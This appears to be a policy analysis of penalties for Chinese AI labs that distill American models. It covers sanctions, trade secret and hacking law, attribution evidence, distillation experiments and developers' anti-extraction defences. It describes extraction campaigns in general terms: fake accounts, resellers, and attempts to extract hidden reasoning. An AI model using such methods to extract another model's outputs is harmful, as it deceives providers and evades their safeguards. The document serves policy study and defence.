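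These bans would protect government systems, but they are poorly designed to deter copying. They depend on which country or company a model comes from, so a Chinese lab that stopped copying would still be banned.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies works in a similar way. In June, Frontado (2026) reported in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* that the Pentagon had added several of China's largest technology firms. Listed companies face restrictions on defense contracts, but not the Entity List's export limits.

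### Lawsuits and prosecutions

Developers could sue under trade secret law. They would have to show that the labs took something secret, which is difficult when the developers sell their models' answers to the public. Their best precedent may be a 2020 appeals court decision about a company that used a program to collect millions of quotes from a rival's insurance website. The court held that taking so much of the database could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so the fake accounts would help the developers' case.

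The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, may fit better. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they are allowed to access, so an ordinary customer who breached a developer's terms probably would not violate it. A developer would have a stronger claim against a lab that came back under false names after being banned.

A successful case would not necessarily hurt a Chinese lab, because the lab may have few assets in the United States and prosecutors cannot easily arrest its employees in China. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) concludes that these laws are probably not enough to deal with coordinated, state-affiliated copying. It supports a new law but wants H.R. 8283 changed to protect legitimate research.

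IAPS recommends another option, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires sanctions for significant trade secret theft that threatens US security. Just Security would not use this law first, because no court has settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets.

| Measure | Who decides | Proof required | What the lab loses | How the lab can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
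| Attackers List (H.R. 8283) | State Department with other agencies | A finding in the assessment | Reputation | The bill has no procedure |
| Entity List | Interagency committee, by majority vote | Reasonable cause based on specific facts | US-controlled goods, software and technology | Written request; removal needs a unanimous vote |
| Asset blocking | President | A finding under H.R. 8283 or an executive order | US assets and nearly all dealings with Americans | Petition, then a federal lawsuit |
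| Procurement ban | Congress and federal agencies | The model's origin | Sales to the US government and its contractors | Lawsuit |
| Civil suit | Judge or jury | More likely than not | Damages; an injunction may forbid further access | Full trial and appeal |
| Prosecution | Jury | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Fines, and prison for anyone US officials can arrest | Full trial and appeal |

The measures that demand the most proof are the hardest to enforce against a lab in China. The government can add a lab to the Entity List or block its assets without the lab's cooperation, but these measures give the lab less chance to show that the accusation is wrong.

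### A lab that rents its chips and gives away its weights

Suppose a Beijing lab rents 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Thai data center. It publishes its model's weights for free and also sells access through its website, where some customers are American.

An Entity List designation would make it illegal to sell the lab American chips without a license, but the lab rents them rather than buying them. The designation alone would probably not end the rental, because the chips would stay with their owner.

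The BIS rule of November 2026 would affect the lab more. The 2,000 chips have a combined total processing performance of 72 million, six times the rule's threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers any company headquartered in China, so the data center would need a license whether or not the lab was on the Entity List. Designation might still make officials less willing to grant the license. It could also increase the risk to suppliers of helping the lab spread its work across small sites below the threshold.

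Americans could keep using the model, since the Entity List restricts what people send to a company and not what they get from it.

Asset blocking would disrupt more of the lab's business. Its American customers would have to stop paying for access, and American cloud companies could not serve it in any country. The Thai data center could legally keep the lab as a customer in some circumstances, but it could not take payment through American banks, and its operator might fear being sanctioned too.

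It is less certain that the government could forbid free downloads of a blocked lab's weights. The emergency powers law does not let the President restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. A lab could argue that published weights are informational materials too, though no court seems to have decided the question. Even if the government could forbid new downloads, it could not recall the copies people already had. An American company that needed a paid license to use the weights commercially would be in a weaker position, because it would have to do business with the blocked lab.

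Twenty months after BIS put Z.AI on the Entity List, the company had released what the National Institute of Standards and Technology called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published on 20 November 2026. Designation may have slowed Z.AI, but it did not stop the company from building and releasing a strong model.

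### The case for penalties

The main argument for penalties is that copying costs foreign labs too little. A developer can close an account, but it usually can't punish the lab behind it. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted cost 5 cents, the three labs together paid about $800,000, far less than the cost of developing a leading model. Losing some accounts would hardly deter them. Just Security concludes that the labs expect large benefits from copying at almost no cost, and that only the government can make it expensive enough that they stop.

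Supporters also want to protect the chip controls. FDD Action (2026) backs H.R. 8283 because it sees distillation as a way for China to get around them.

The joint report also found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The chairmen wrote that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap" and that it hoped to make foreign users dependent on its models. If so, American developers pay for the original research and then lose customers to the copies.

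Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The section "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" is about one page long, compared with about five pages on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. The committees seem to treat penalties as one part of a response that also needs better defenses and an American alternative.

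Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues more narrowly that the government should sanction "industrial-scale fraud" but not distillation itself, because every AI lab uses the technique and nobody could enforce a ban on it. Fedasiuk expects these sanctions to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, and thinks existing law gives the government the powers it needs.

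Fedasiuk's standard is easier to defend than the one in H.R. 8283. Fake identities and networks of thousands of accounts are strong evidence that a lab knew it was evading a ban, while a breach of terms may be an honest mistake or ordinary research. Congress could adopt his standard by requiring both deception and a minimum scale. The law would then exclude the German student but still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

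Developers can make copying harder than the argument for penalties usually assumes. In October 2026, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of Claude's reasoning that copiers could extract, according to Zhou. It also began charging for some malicious requests that returned nothing useful. David Sacks suggested that such defenses might reduce the need for the government to step in. But Anthropic warned that copiers would move to less protected services unless other developers and cloud companies took similar steps. A penalty on a foreign lab would apply whichever American model it copied.

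## Objections to the penalties and the evidence on copying

Opponents of the penalties doubt that the government can tell who did the copying, that copying breaks any law, and that sanctions would hurt the right people. How much these objections matter depends on how much Chinese models derive from American ones, which outsiders can only partly measure.

### Identifying the copier

A developer can see which account sent a request, but that account may belong to a reseller and carry traffic for several labs. Anthropic's February report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, linked campaigns to labs through request metadata, shared infrastructure and the timing of new products. For example, when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's campaign moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That is consistent with a lab rushing to copy the model, but a reseller's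 ordinary customers might also switch quickly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese labs with "high confidence". It also reports that one pool of accounts used by Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, which a lab can do without opening an account. If "high confidence" means a 95 percent chance of being right and the seven judgments are independent, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

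Developers cannot access some of the evidence on copying. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that customers can also use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and that Amazon promises not to share those customers' inputs and outputs with model developers.

Outsiders depend on the labs' competitors for most of the remaining evidence, and the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China has a classified annex. Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model shows why this is a problem. Anthropic's September report describes extensive copying by Moonshot, but mostly from Claude Opus, and does not mention Moonshot copying Fable. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that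 the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect on K3. Kratsios may have information that Anthropic and Lambert lack, but he has not published it.

Supporters of penalties can reply that sanctions have never required courtroom proof, and that three developers independently described similar methods. This reply is fair for the largest campaigns but weaker for a lab that one company has accused on the basis of shared accounts. An outside auditor could check the account records under a confidentiality agreement, an arrangement Toner suggests for other sensitive information from AI developers.

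### What the law says about training on outputs

Contract law gives developers their simplest claim, because their terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a lab that buys access or transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the terms. Damages are also hard to calculate when the copier paid the normal price. Lambert's earlier Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, notes that no developer had taken action against smaller model builders who broke the same rule.

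Copyright law helps developers very little. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright, so many model outputs probably aren't protected. When a user contributes enough for an output to qualify, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give any rights in it to the user.

The developers also have reason not to press a copyright claim too hard. In June 2025 a federal judge agreed with Anthropic that training a model on books was fair use, though he did not excuse its library of pirated copies. A company that defends its own training this way would struggle to argue that others may not train on text its model generated. Copyright law might also weaken the contract claim. In 2024 a judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that copied public posts, partly because X was trying to create a private version of copyright.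 A lab accused of copying could try the same argument, although developers sell their outputs to customers rather than posting them publicly.

Trade secret law fits better, at least for a model's reasoning. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anthropic shows customers Claude's answers but only a summary of the reasoning behind them, so using false accounts to get the full reasoning looks more like stealing a secret than collecting the answers does. Toner adds that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. No court has settled either point.

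China's Commerce Ministry says the accusations have no legal basis, according to China Daily. That goes too far, because using stolen credit cards and login details, as Anthropic alleges some resellers did, is illegal whatever the purpose. It is much less clear whether the training itself is illegal. Congress could make it an offense, but it would be fairer to punish labs only for what they do after the law changes.

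### Ordinary research

In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert (2026) objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it lumps together a training method that every lab uses and the abuse of someone else's service. He worries that the resulting bills will harm American companies that build on Chinese models.

American labs also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. This was lawful, but the Senate's proposed Pentagon ban also covers models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, and Zhou notes that its definition includes distillation. The ban could cover Inkling, depending on how officials read "substantially".

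This objection is mostly about how the offense is drafted. CNAS defines it as extraction at scale, through unauthorized access, for the benefit of a foreign adversary. That definition would exclude nearly all academic work, whereas under H.R. 8283 as introduced, a single breach of a company's terms could count.

### American users of Chinese models

An Entity List designation does not stop a lab from publishing its weights, and asset blocking might not either. But the House committees found that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and blocking could cost a lab the revenue from those agreements.

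The same sanctions would also cause problems for companies that use Chinese models. The committees examined the use of these models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that replacing a model can take months of work. According to China's Commerce Ministry, nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

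The committees think waiting would cost more. Years after the first official warnings, Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American telephone networks. That is a good reason to limit dependence on Chinese models early, but a weak reason to punish copying in particular, because a model that a Chinese lab built without copying would create the same dependence.

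### Retaliation and talks on AI safety

China has threatened to respond to sanctions, and its 2025 controls on rare earths showed that it can do serious damage. It could also restrict foreign access to its most advanced AI models. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered doing so.

The penalties could also disrupt talks on AI safety. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China has broken off similar talks over other disputes. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

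The climate talks resumed after about three months, and Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than a few AI companies do. Sanctions on one lab would therefore probably not end all contact, though sanctions on Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, might provoke a stronger reaction. The trade-off also depends on how long penalties would delay Chinese AI. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* predicts that China will reach advanced AI within a few years whatever Washington does, and recommends that the United States promote rules that apply to everyone. If that forecast is right, a delay of a few months may be worth less than a working channel to Beijing.

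### What a student model gains from a teacher

Several experiments have measured how much a model improves when it trains on a stronger model's outputs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 difficult questions and trained an open model from Alibaba on a Google model's answers and reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 paper compared two ways of improving a similar model. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes, and the other was training on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1.

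Two 2026 experiments tested how much student models gain from the teacher's reasoning. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (*The Distillation Game*, 2026) trained a small Meta model either on questions with bare answers or on reasoning from leading commercial models. Anthropic trained student models on either full or summarized reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. 许 (2026) reported Anthropic's results in a Chinese-language news article, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

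| Experiment | Student | Test | Score with less help | Score with more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Competition math (AIME 2024) | 26.7% before training | 50.0% after 1,000 examples |
| DeepSeek | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Competition math (AIME 2024) | 47.0% with its own reinforcement learning | 72.6% with R1's examples |
| Allouah and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 3.4% with bare answers | 52–55% with reasoning |
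| Allouah and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Harder math (MATH) | 11% with bare answers | 12–16% with reasoning |
| Anthropic | Not named in the news report | Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.8% with summaries | 80.4% with full reasoning |

A few good examples can teach a model a lot. In the first experiment, the student solved 15 of the 30 exam questions, up from 8. DeepSeek also found that copying a stronger model worked much better than practice. But the teacher, R1, which scored 79.8 percent on the same exam, had to be trained largely through reinforcement learning. A lab can use distillation to catch up cheaply, but only if someone has already built a stronger model to copy.

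The gain varies widely with the task. Allouah and colleagues found a very large improvement in grade-school math and a small one in harder problems. The large gain is probably somewhat misleading, since a model trained on bare answers learns to skip the working and does worse than it could. Anthropic's comparison measures only how much full reasoning helps over summaries. It cannot show the total gain because it includes no score for the same student model without help from Claude.

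None of these experiments reproduces the training of a leading Chinese model, which is far larger and goes through many more stages. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves reasoning more.

### From small experiments to Chinese labs

Lambert estimated in February that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic had reported contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, contained about 20 billion. He thought the copying could meaningfully improve a model but did not consider it crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities.

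Lambert's main reason is that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to make its own attempts at each problem. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and a lab cannot use Claude's attempts instead. It can have Claude grade them, as DeepSeek allegedly did, but Lambert considers such grades too unreliable to help much. He also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

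Copying has since grown much larger, if Anthropic's later counts are right. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, or 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens at Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. It counted 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times the February total. Lambert had called DeepSeek's use negligible based on the February total, and that judgment now looks out of date.

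But the new totals probably overstate the training value. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. Part of the traffic was therefore ordinary use that the labs may or may not have saved for training.

The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. CNAS argues indirectly that copying has a large effect, since well-funded companies in a very competitive market would not put so much effort into it if it were not worthwhile. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is decent evidence that copying helps, but copying can be worthwhile even if it saves only a few weeks.

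Most independent analysts give the Chinese labs more credit. Kyle Chan told the House select committee in April that the copying campaigns "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls copying useful for starting a model's reasoning training but "far from being the primary driver". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending copying would set the labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent labs most because large technology companies have valuable data of their own. If so, penalties would do the most harm to companies like Moonshot and the least to Alibaba, which copied the most by Anthropic's count.

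### How far ahead American models are

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that complain of copying, says distillation helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the gap had narrowed less. According to Just Security, the institute put open-weight models six to ten months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. The midpoint of the range fell by about a third, compared with two-thirds in Meserole's estimate. The institute compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, although the best open models are Chinese.

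Neither figure shows why the gap shrank. Chinese labs have obtained chips through smuggling and rental. They can also repeat discoveries that richer labs have already paid for, an approach that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses. Toner describes other kinds of theft. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a jury convicted a Google engineer in January 2026 of taking information about the company's AI chips, and hackers stole four terabytes of data from the training data company Mercor that spring.

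The measurements also have problems. A lab can train its model to do well on popular tests, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that distillation can bring a model's benchmark scores close to its teacher's even when it does not reproduce the teacher's other behavior. The significance of a gap measured in months also depends on the pace of progress. A model that is twice as capable as another is eight months ahead if abilities double every eight months, but only four months ahead if the doubling time falls to four months.

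Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, because the public cannot use them. Yet the House committees report that an open-weight model from Z.AI could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Z.AI apparently reached that level without copying Mythos. But Anthropic says that Z.AI copied the hacking abilities of another American developer's best model, so the case does not show that Z.AI reached that level on its own.

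### Evidence that would settle more of the question

According to CNAS, the ideal experiment would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without it. No outsider has the model or the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments with open models would be much cheaper and could at least show whether the gains from copying shrink as student models get larger and go through more reinforcement learning.

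Evidence that copied text went into a model reveals little about how much the model learned from it. For example, some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. It is also inconclusive that Chinese models do best on the skills that labs copied most. CNAS acknowledges that Chinese labs lag on abstract puzzles and do better on science and programming. This pattern is consistent with copying, but also with a decision to work on profitable skills first.

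Anthropic's new defenses could serve as a natural experiment. If copying is essential, the labs that relied on Claude should fall behind in programming and tool use over the next few model generations, while labs that copied less should not. The November limits on renting chips will complicate the comparison because they took effect only weeks after Anthropic announced the results. But they affect all Chinese labs, so differences between the labs would still be informative.

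### Blocking the copying instead

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" for the reported 90 to 99 percent drop in copying. The company hides Claude's full reasoning and uses automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. It says the filters wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 requests, and it has closed some accounts within two hours of an attack.

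Defenses like these avoid most of the objections to penalties. A developer can block a suspicious request without having to identify the lab that sent it or prove that anyone broke the law, and without provoking Beijing. These defenses also cast doubt on Lambert's February view that stopping distillation completely was almost impossible, though Anthropic has not done so.

The remaining copying could still be useful. If the reduction applied evenly to the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would be left. The top of that range is close to the total that alarmed officials in Washington in February. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment, student models did fairly well with summaries alone.

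Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that one of the new safeguards affects legitimate uses, and some developers have had to change their software. According to 许, Anthropic also says it turned away "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A developer with weaker finances might prefer to keep those customers.
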